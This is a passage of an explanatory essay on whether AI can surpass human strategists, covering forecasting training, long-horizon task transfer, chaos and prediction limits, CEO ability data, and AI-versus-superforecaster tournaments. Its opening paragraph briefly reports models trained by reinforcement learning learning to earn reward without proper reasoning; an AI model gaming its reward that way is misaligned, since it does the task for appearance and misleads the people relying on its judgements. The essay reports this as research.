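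Even clear outcomes do not guarantee that a model will learn to reason properly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the models learned to earn reward without proper reasoning, so the researchers first had to train them on examples of good arguments.

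These results show that models can learn judgement from real outcomes without waiting years for each one. But the best feedback still comes from questions that resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on new questions every day, chooses those that should resolve by the following day, and discards any whose answer it can't find in time. Questions about past events can cover longer periods, but a model can't practise forecasting an event if it has already seen the outcome.

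A forecaster also gets no feedback on actions it might have taken. Training on resolved questions could teach an AI to predict whether an airline will enter a market. But to decide whether its own airline should enter, the AI has to predict how rivals would respond, and the record shows only what happened after the choice that was actually made.

### From short tasks to long ones

Dai's hope of working up from smaller strategic problems depends on skills carrying over to larger ones. An AI might first learn to run a sales campaign, then a department, then a company. Nobody has tested that whole progression, but several experiments have tested whether skill at short tasks carries over to longer or different ones.

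In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school maths problems into chains, where each problem after the first required the previous answer. Their model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. Long tasks can therefore be even harder than the dead-end calculation implies, because keeping track of earlier results is a separate skill.

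More practice on single problems hardly improved performance on long chains, and starting with five-problem chains did not help either. Lengthening the chains gradually, from one problem to five, worked much better. Motwani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the amount of training this approach needs grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. The approach doesn't require scores for intermediate stages, but it does require tasks of every length.

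In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to process tables by copying correct actions. After training on four-step tasks, the model completed all 20 four-step tests, 5 of 20 eight-step tests and none of 20 sixteen-step tests. When the researchers hid the contents of tables that the next step did not need, the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tests. It had mostly learned the individual steps, but failed on longer tasks as irrelevant information accumulated. A strategist has to deal with far more irrelevant information, without anyone to hide it.

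Training on a wider range of tasks has given better results. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated online services, first one at a time and then in combinations where, for example, a restaurant booking might depend on when a flight landed. The models improved on outside tests and showed some transfer to longer tasks. Mehta and colleagues' model, trained on office work, got better at repairing software even though its training included no software engineering.

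| Study | Training tasks | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Chains of one to five maths problems | Chains of eight problems | 0% | 2% |
| Motwani and colleagues | The same | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 5% | 11% |
| Nie and colleagues | Four-step table tasks | Sixteen-step table tasks | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Yu and colleagues | Linked online services | Planning purchases under constraints | 2% | 11% |
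| Mehta and colleagues | Long office tasks | Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 21% | 26% |

Some of this improvement seems to come from general working habits. Mehta and colleagues' model ran a formal test of its work in 73% of its software attempts, up from 38% before training. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives a model too little information to improve it much beyond the tasks its developers chose. But the evidence comes from one training run, in which the model first learned to imitate a stronger one, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the improvement. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, had found similar transfer from a simulated customer-support department to other tests of tool use.

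All the models in the table were far smaller than the best systems of late 2026, so their low scores do not show how well those systems would do. The kind of task is a more lasting limitation of this evidence. Mehta and colleagues' office tasks typically took 30 to 40 actions and had goals specified in advance. A program could check the finished work, and no rival changed its plans in response. An agent can become very good at such work without ever deciding which market to enter, or when to abandon a plan that has met all its targets so far.

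## Does greater intelligence help less as plans get longer?

Even if developers could train an AI strategist, its intelligence might not give it much advantage, because the future may be too hard to predict for extra intelligence to improve long plans much. Barak and Edelman argued this in their 2022 essay. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and many other technical jobs, but think an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

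### Why long plans might not reward intelligence

Their argument starts with prediction. Uncertainty grows as a forecaster looks further ahead, so good forecasts take more skill and data. At first, this gives a more skilled forecaster a bigger advantage. But many systems become unpredictable beyond some point, after which the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule, such as assuming that the economy will grow at its usual rate.

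Weather forecasting has improved, but its range is still limited. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, except by knowing what is usual for the season.

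Barak and Edelman describe companies and societies as "chaotic" because they involve long periods and many people who are hard to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. They claim only that the social world has this sensitivity, not that it meets the full mathematical definition of chaos.

They also compare planning in chess with planning in business. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to the replies after that. The only explanation for the move may be a huge tree of possibilities. If each side has ten sensible options per turn, five turns each produce ten billion lines of play. The rules of chess fix what every move does, but in business each branch depends on a guess about people, and one wrong guess near the start can make the rest of the tree useless.

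A company that sells a product at a loss to gain market share gives up money now for a later benefit. Its managers can understand the reason, and after a few months they can check whether the share is growing. Barak and Edelman think that plans too intricate for people to follow would have little advantage over plans like this, and that company boards would be unwilling to trust the intricate ones blindly.

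Barak also argued, in reply to readers, that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part of any long-run outcome. The rest is noise, and complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to it.

### How far ahead better information reaches

A short calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ, and the error grows exponentially at a rate λ. After t years, the error is δe^(λt), where e is about 2.718. If the forecast is useful only while its error stays below D, it remains useful until δe^(λt) = D. Solving for t gives the usable horizon:

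t = (1/λ) × ln(D/δ)

With λ = 0.5 a year, errors double about every 1.4 years. If D is 1, better measurement extends the horizon as follows.

| Initial error | Usable horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 years |
| 0.01 | 9.2 years |
| 0.001 | 13.8 years |
| 0.0001 | 18.4 years |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds only another 4.6 years. Pinball is a more extreme case. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* cites an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk in the machine. After 12 hits, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. A player who initially knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom would then be unsure of it by about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the width of the ball.

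But an AI might improve on human precision by far more than a factor of ten. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that the head of Amazon can read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, and estimated that an AI in the same job could take in about 30 million times as much information. Averaging independent measurements reduces error by a factor of the square root of their number, so in the best case 30 million times the data would cut the error by a factor of about 5,500 and add 17 years to the horizon. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because records of customers' clicks contain little information about a rival's plans, and extra data does not correct a mistaken model of how the market works.

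Under the formula, a strategist can also extend the horizon without measuring more precisely. A plan that can tolerate an error of 10 instead of 1 gains 4.6 years, the same as from a tenfold improvement in precision. Halving the rate at which errors grow doubles the horizon.

That rate varies widely between subjects. A government can estimate how many 18-year-olds its country will have in ten years, because those children are already eight, but it can't predict nearly as confidently who will be leading a neighbouring country. AI Impacts suggests that Barak and Edelman should therefore consider how chaotic or complex a system is, as well as how far ahead someone is planning.

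Another reader objected that the mathematics of chaos applies to systems that stay within a limited range, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so a plan to accumulate them might succeed even if nobody could predict the details. Barak answered that a simple rule already captures this steady growth. That is a good answer for forecasting the growth of a whole economy, but it is less convincing for a company choosing between two technologies, because the company can't use a rule about average growth to decide which to develop.

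### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where it would bounce unpredictably, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. The post *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued from the game that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player, though it acknowledged in a footnote that professionals play this way. A commenter replied that the footnote undermined the argument, because a player can control a ball without being able to predict its free motion. Another commenter quoted a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on.

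The first commenter argued that fast reactions, accurate predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems that are fast but not very clever can hold it in place.

Suppose, using the same numbers as before, that a company can measure its drift from its intended course to within 0.1, and that the drift grows at λ = 0.5. Without correction, the drift reaches 1 after 4.6 years. If the company corrects its course every three months, the drift never grows much beyond 0.11, however long the plan lasts.

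Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones to someone who can keep adjusting, even when adjusting causes large losses and the distant future is very uncertain. In their model, the best decision changes over time for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. The decision-maker loses more the further a choice is from the best one, and also loses something by changing course. Both losses grow with the square of the distance, so one large change causes a greater loss than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

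A small example built on this model shows how that can happen. A company sets its capacity at the start of each year. Demand is about to rise by 10 units and stay there. Each year, the company loses half the square of the gap between capacity and demand, and changing capacity by x units costs x²/2. If it responds as well as possible, its total losses depend on when it learns of the rise:

| When the company learns of the rise | Total loss | Total loss if changing capacity costs ten times as much |
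|---|---|---|
| After setting that year's capacity | 81 | 185 |
| Just before setting it | 31 | 135 |
| Many years earlier | 22 | 78 |

In the first case, last-minute knowledge saves 50, while years of extra warning save only another 9. When changing capacity is expensive, the extra warning saves 57, because the company can spread the change over several years.

Keeping options open also reduces the need for foresight. In the earlier choice between two three-year plans, Plan B beat the safe Plan A only if the chance q that a rival would copy it was below 0.4. Suppose the company can see what the rival does in the first year and then switch to Plan A, earning 10 in each of the remaining years. If the rival copies, the company ends up with −10 + 10 + 10 = 10 instead of 0. Plan B is then worth 50 − 40q, which beats 30 whenever q is below 0.5. Without the option to switch, a company that chose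 Plan B because it estimated q at 0.3 when it was really 0.5 would earn 5 less on average than with Plan A. With the option, it would lose nothing on average, because both plans are worth 30 when q is 0.5.

All of this assumes that the strategist can notice a problem in time to correct it. Millner and Heyen make an exception for one-shot decisions such as planting a crop, which a farmer cannot change when the weather turns out badly. Starting a war or selling a company is similar. Germany could have called off its submarines after the United States entered the war in 1917, but that would not have made the United States leave it. Their model also leaves out rivals who respond. A competitor may notice the strategist's corrections and counter them, so that the strategist has to keep changing what it is aiming for.

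Steering is therefore only a partial answer to Barak and Edelman's argument. It lets people and machines carry out long plans without long forecasts, but a more intelligent planner might not carry them out much better. Some very good controllers are extremely simple. For example, vibrating the pivot of an upside-down pendulum quickly enough keeps it upright without any prediction. An AI might gain more from reacting quickly than from thinking deeply, and it would gain little from either if it had to wait for a parliament or a factory to act.

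Greater intelligence would help more if it found better places to intervene. The pinball commenter gave the example of hurricanes. A government that can't predict them could reduce the damage by changing its tax and insurance policies decades in advance so that they no longer subsidise holiday homes on the coast. This plan hardly depends on the path of any particular storm. It is also easy for people to understand, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that useful strategies need not be intricate.

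One reader of their essay questioned whether long-term strategy needs a special kind of thinking. On this view, planning for the distant future consists mostly of short tasks, such as organising information, comparing options and improving a draft. An AI that excelled at those tasks might write a better ten-year plan even if it couldn't predict events ten years ahead.

### Small advantages that add up

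Barak and Edelman's critics also argued that a slight advantage in prediction can decide a conflict or make a fortune. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may choose a better day to attack. An investor who is slightly better at predicting prices can make the same kind of bet repeatedly.

Consider a series of independent contests with equal stakes, in which one side has a 52% chance of winning each contest. Its chance of finishing with more wins than losses depends on the length of the series.

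| Number of contests | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The figure for ten contests is below 50% because the two sides often tie. Over 1,000 contests, the stronger side wins 520 on average, and luck typically moves that total up or down by about 16. The stronger side therefore usually wins more than half, even though its advantage is too small to notice in any single contest.

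But strategists may not face enough separate contests. A retailer makes thousands of decisions about prices and stock, while a president may decide whether to go to war only once or twice. The contests may also not be independent. If 1,000 investments depend on ten forecasts about interest rates, 100 on each, the investor's chance of finishing ahead falls from 89% to 43%.

Even a strategist with a real advantage can be ruined by betting too much at a time. Suppose a company gains 1% of its wealth with each win and loses 1% with each defeat. After 520 wins and 480 losses, it has 42% more than it started with. If it stakes 10% each time instead, the same record leaves it with 64% less, because a 10% gain does not make up for a 10% loss.

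An AI would benefit most from this kind of accumulation in areas with many small decisions and quick results, such as trading and advertising. Barak and Edelman already expect AI to do well there. The example conflicts with their conclusion only if an agent can use those gains to succeed in larger contests, for instance by buying companies with trading profits.

### How much room is there above the best human strategists?

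AI Impacts uses three games to show that how much a machine can improve on human play varies. Almost everyone learns as a child how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do much better. In chess, the best programs have outplayed the best people since 1997. Neither people nor machines can predict a pinball's path over many bounces. Real strategy probably contains problems of all three kinds.

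Intelligence helps most with problems like chess, so AI Impacts agrees that intelligence helps less as a system becomes harder to predict. But AI Impacts disagrees that modest skill must be enough to perform best in such a system, because discovering good simple rules and knowing when to use them can be very hard. It concludes that Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect the gap between people and AI to be smaller, but not close to zero.

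*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that some arguments from chaos would rule out human planning too, yet people do plan. Showing that AI could not do much better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the patterns worth finding, and continued human progress suggests that they haven't. This argument is effective against the claim that chaos makes superhuman strategy impossible, but Barak and Edelman claim only that AI's advantage in strategy would be small. Testing that claim requires evidence about strategists.

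Barak and Edelman offer the average test scores below, from research in Sweden by Dal Bó and colleagues. Men called up for military service took a written test, usually at 18, of problem-solving and of verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability. The army scored it from 1 to 9, with 5 as the middle score. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

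| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
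| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders of large companies score lower than doctors on tests of cognitive ability but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that long-term decisions depend less than short-term ones do on the ability to process information, which they consider AI's main advantage. If leadership depended mainly on that ability, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population.

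The scores show that people can rise to lead a large company without exceptional test results, but they are much weaker evidence about whether greater intelligence would improve a leader's decisions. Several readers pointed out that a job requiring many qualities rarely goes to the person who is strongest in just one of them.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose boards choose the most suitable 0.1% of people. If overall suitability follows a bell curve, those chosen will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. If suitability has a correlation of r with test scores, they will average 3.37r standard deviations above the mean on the test. With r = 0.25, that is 0.84, almost exactly the figure for large companies. Charm, experience, energy and luck could account for the rest of the boards' choices, even if a higher score always made a chief executive somewhat better at the job.

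This calculation also partly supports Barak and Edelman, since a correlation of 0.25 means test scores account for only about 6% of the differences in suitability. But it is based on the people boards choose, who may not be the people who would do best. A profession that selects people mainly by examinations would have high average scores however long its decisions took to have an effect.

Chief executives' average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest companies in the table to 6.7 in the largest, where decisions affect more people and probably take longer to have their full effect. If intelligence were less useful over longer horizons, one might expect scores to fall as companies get larger. But larger companies may simply attract better candidates because they pay more.

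The test could not have identified the extraordinary minds Barak and Edelman were looking for. About 4% of those tested got the top score of 9, so someone who barely made the top 4% scored the same as someone in the top 0.1%. The test also covered only men, usually decades before they became leaders. No human score can show what would happen far outside the human range. Barak accepted this in the discussion, but said there was no evidence of a sudden jump in strategic ability beyond that range.

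Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, looked more closely at Swedish chief executives, using the records of about a million men. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in non-cognitive ability, which includes social skills and initiative. More than a hundred times as many men in corporate management had a better combination of these traits than the median large-company head but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

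Pay rose almost linearly with scores across the whole range, but the correlation was fairly weak. In Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, Knüpfer suggested that many of the most able people may not want such a stressful and uncertain job. If so, chief executives' scores may underestimate how useful ability would be in the role.

These findings fit Gooen's view that companies do not choose executives mainly for strategic insight. *Are CEOs Different?*, a study of candidates for senior management jobs, found that those who were hired scored higher on interpersonal skills than candidates overall. But some of those skills, such as the ability to win over a rival's best engineers or hold an alliance together, are strategic in Weinstein-Raun's sense.

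If Gooen is right, current executives may be much worse at strategy than people could be. An AI could then outperform them while still being far from the theoretical limit. But some of the best human strategists may work elsewhere, and a company that wanted better strategy could hire them. Gooen also thinks that conventional wisdom is often fairly good, so opportunities to make much better decisions are not common.

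Barak and Edelman doubt that companies are making a large mistake in whom they hire as chief executives. The job is so well paid that boards would presumably have started choosing cleverer people if they performed much better. This assumes that boards can recognise better performance, which is hard when results come late and nobody can rerun a decision.

### How much do leaders affect results?

Better strategists would have less to offer if changing the leader of a company or country made little difference. Adams and colleagues cite three earlier studies to support the view that chief executives do make a difference to their companies. The size of that difference is hard to measure because luck can look much like skill.

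Suppose ten companies have chief executives who have no effect on performance. Each company's yearly return on its investments varies at random, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each executive serves for five years. Averaging over five years reduces the standard deviation to 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, but the most successful company will still typically earn about 14 points a year more than the least successful. A business magazine could easily praise one executive and blame the other for a difference that is due to chance.

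If executives do differ, and the standard deviation of their real effects is 2 points a year, skill still explains only a sixth of the differences between their five-year records. Luck contributes a variance of 20 to their average annual results over that period, and skill contributes 4. Skill would explain half of the differences only after 25 years in the job. Attributing all the differences to the executives would therefore greatly overestimate their importance, but a single career would usually be too short to prove that an executive had skill.

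Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same executives from one company to another. They can also look for lasting differences in company policies, such as how much to borrow or invest, which vary less with luck than profits do. Adams and colleagues found that ability and height were only weakly related to such differences between executives. But a distinctive policy isn't necessarily a good one, so this is limited evidence about strategic skill.

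National leaders are even harder to compare. Few countries face the same problems at the same time, and an economy may grow because of a good harvest or a boom abroad. Voters and parties also tend to replace leaders when things are going badly, so conditions may improve afterward just because they were unusually bad before. Leaders' unexpected deaths are a fairer test, since the timing has little to do with performance. If growth changed more after such deaths than in other years, that would be good evidence that leaders matter, though it would not separate the effect of their strategy from that of their other qualities.

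A leader's success may also depend on the situation. In the discussion of the essay, Barak noted that historians typically rank Abraham Lincoln as the best American president, but said he might not have handled the Cold War or the 1970s energy crisis as well. A reader replied that circumstances affect performance in every field, including mathematics, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce very one-sided results.

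All these methods compare one human leader with another. Small differences would mean either that strategy has little influence on results or that the leaders are about equally good at it. Comparing chess champions with one another would not have shown how much better a program could play.

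## Can AI judge uncertain prospects better than people?

To find out how far AI could surpass human strategists, researchers have to test both on the same task. This is easiest with strategic foresight, which means accurately predicting uncertain outcomes that matter to a strategy, such as whether a new product will sell or a neighbouring country will go to war. People and machines can make predictions from the same information, and researchers can later check whose were closer to what happened.

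### The venture tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports such a test on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that inventors hope to make. The researchers asked forecasters which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money, would raise the most. The projects all launched after the models' training data ended, so they could not have appeared in that data. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers put them on record before the outcomes were known.

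An AI model first condensed each project's page into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks. The summaries left out the project's name and how much it had raised. Nineteen language models then compared the projects two at a time, writing an analysis of each pair before choosing the more likely winner. Each model compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Its ranking ordered the 30 projects by how many times it chose each one.

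Two groups of people worked from the same summaries. The first was 346 managers with experience evaluating business options. Each made three comparisons, and the researchers combined all the answers into one ranking. The second was three investors, all current or recent students at a leading business school, who had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. Each ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, so they could not consult an AI.

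The main measure was rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the true one. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, around 0 if the prediction is no better than random, and −1 if it is exactly backwards. If d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place, and n is the number of projects, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all the d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose two investors, X and Y, rank five projects.

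| Project | Money raised | Actual place | X's prediction | Y's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | $40,000 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | $10,000 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | $1,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | $100 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Y's gaps are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so Y's rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The squares of X's gaps add up to 20, so X's rank correlation is 0. Yet if each investor could back only one project, X would choose the one that raised $400,000 and Y the one that raised $40,000.

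In the real tournament, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |

Twelve of the 19 models had a higher rank correlation than the best investor. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that the managers or the weakest investor did better than random ordering. Csaszar and colleagues say the best investor was right about three times in five, but the 67% in their detailed results fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

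The evidence that AI beat the managers' ranking is strong, but the evidence that it beat the best investor is weaker, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good forecasters. The comparison also favours the models because it sets the best of 19 models against the best of three people, with both chosen after the results came in. A second round tested only the models, on 26 new projects. Correlations were lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, which makes luck a less likely explanation for Gemini's success.

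The managers' result shows why the choice of measure matters. The five most successful projects raised about 88% of all the money, and one alone raised $481,926. The managers identified most of that value and erred mainly on mediocre projects, where mistakes cost an investor little. A fund that backed their top five would have done about as well as one that followed Gemini. But so much depends on a single project that the managers may have been lucky.

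Csaszar and colleagues then tried combining forecasts. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Combining all the models, all the people, or everyone together also did worse than Gemini. Only the combination of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Csaszar calls the loss from adding human judgement an "augmentation trap" (Smelser 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). However, the researchers only calculated these combinations, and nobody discussed a project with an AI or changed their mind after reading its analysis. A fund also has to choose its forecaster before knowing which one will turn out best.

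The task was also easier than most strategic judgement. The projects were all of one kind, and most outcomes were only days or weeks away. Raising money on Kickstarter does not show that a company can make its product or earn a profit. No rival responded to the forecasts, and the forecasters did not have to make any project succeed. The human forecasters were not an elite group. Csaszar told Smelser that chess had a world champion for a computer to beat, whereas nobody knows who the best strategic forecaster is.

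### How to score a probability

The recognised elite in general forecasting are "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate over many questions. Several organisations now compare them with AI. Most questions in these comparisons ask for a probability, such as the chance that a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. Because one outcome is little evidence of skill, the organisers average scores over many questions.

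The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 70% will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates and answers 90% will do worse, averaging 0.25. But no forecaster, however intelligent, can average less than 0.21 on questions like this one, because the outcome depends partly on luck.

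Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares teams by using logarithms. If both teams forecast the same question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the bots say 60% and the professionals say 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75), or about −29, if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the bots score about +69, because they gave that outcome 40% and the professionals gave it 20%.

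### AI against the best forecasters in 2026

At the start of 2026, people were still ahead. In February, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters expected AI to pass the top human forecasters within a few years, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.)

Metaculus has since recorded a rapid change. In each tournament, it compares a team of its professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In the spring 2026 contest, both teams answered 99 questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to petrol prices. The ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

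*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, has the latest figures. The last column below converts each score into the probability that the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the professionals gave it.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability as a share of professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
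| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could have been slightly better or still a few points worse. In the individual rankings, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

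The bots' results also help explain why combining forecasts failed in the venture tournament. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, a team of the best two bots beat the best bot alone. Combining forecasts can help when the forecasters are about equally good, but adding many weaker ones makes the combined forecast worse.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, points to a similar result. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters in May on "dataset" questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. By July, Cassi's system had also ranked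 above them on "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although experiments have found that teams do better. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus results largely answer this objection, because the professional forecasters there worked as a team on current questions.

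Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so an AI can do well by copying it. This objection matters more for strategy because matching a public price, though an achievement, gives a company no advantage over rivals who can look up the same price. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated that, by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the prices they received, and none, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system, had reliably done better.

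The Financial Times tested whether an AI could improve on the market's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters were certain there would be a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s percent. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison, and being certain and right about one likely event shows little skill.

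Trading profits would be better evidence that AI can improve on market prices. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and now had competitors. The post attributes much of this kind of success to speed and diligence. A skilled person might need hours to find and study one mispriced bet, while an AI can make hundreds of bets a week. Traders profit by beating whoever else is in the market, which may not require better judgement than the best people have.

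The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots, has been close too. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. Shortly before the summer tournament ended, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind the spring's third-placed bot, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. These rankings involve a lot of luck, though. Only two of the people who finished in the spring's top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer.

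Overall, the evidence suggests that at the end of 2026 the best specialised AI systems were about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

### Is the human level a ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that such events have a high "irreducible error", like the 0.21 in the earlier example, and that people are already close to it. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

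The venture tournament does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it was not about geopolitics and its human participants were not trained forecasters. The Metaculus professionals are much closer to the group that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. As of December 2026, the bots have not yet clearly beaten those professionals, so the prediction has held.

But these results only weakly support a ceiling, since an AI that will surpass people must first match them. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed almost the whole gap. Their further gain by the summer was too small to show whether they were still improving. Astral Codex Ten, whose author usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, found no decisive refutation of their prediction. It expected the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

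Good forecasters seem to be much less accurate than they could be in at least one subject, AI progress. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single miss like this could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are not just luck, and a better forecaster could avoid some of them.

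De Neufville also thinks AI forecasters can improve. They still can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes apply probability wrongly. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the analysis. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If better research improves forecasts, AI could keep improving even where its judgement is no better than a person's.

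### From a forecast to a decision

A perfect forecast has limited value if the choice is already fairly clear. In the earlier example, Plan A earned 30, while Plan B earned 50, or nothing if a rival copied it. If the company knew in advance what the rival would do, it would choose Plan A when the rival was going to copy and Plan B otherwise.

| Chance that the rival copies | Expected payoff without the forecast | Expected payoff with a perfect forecast | Gain |
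|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 49 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 40% | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| 70% | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| 95% | 30 | 31 | 1 |

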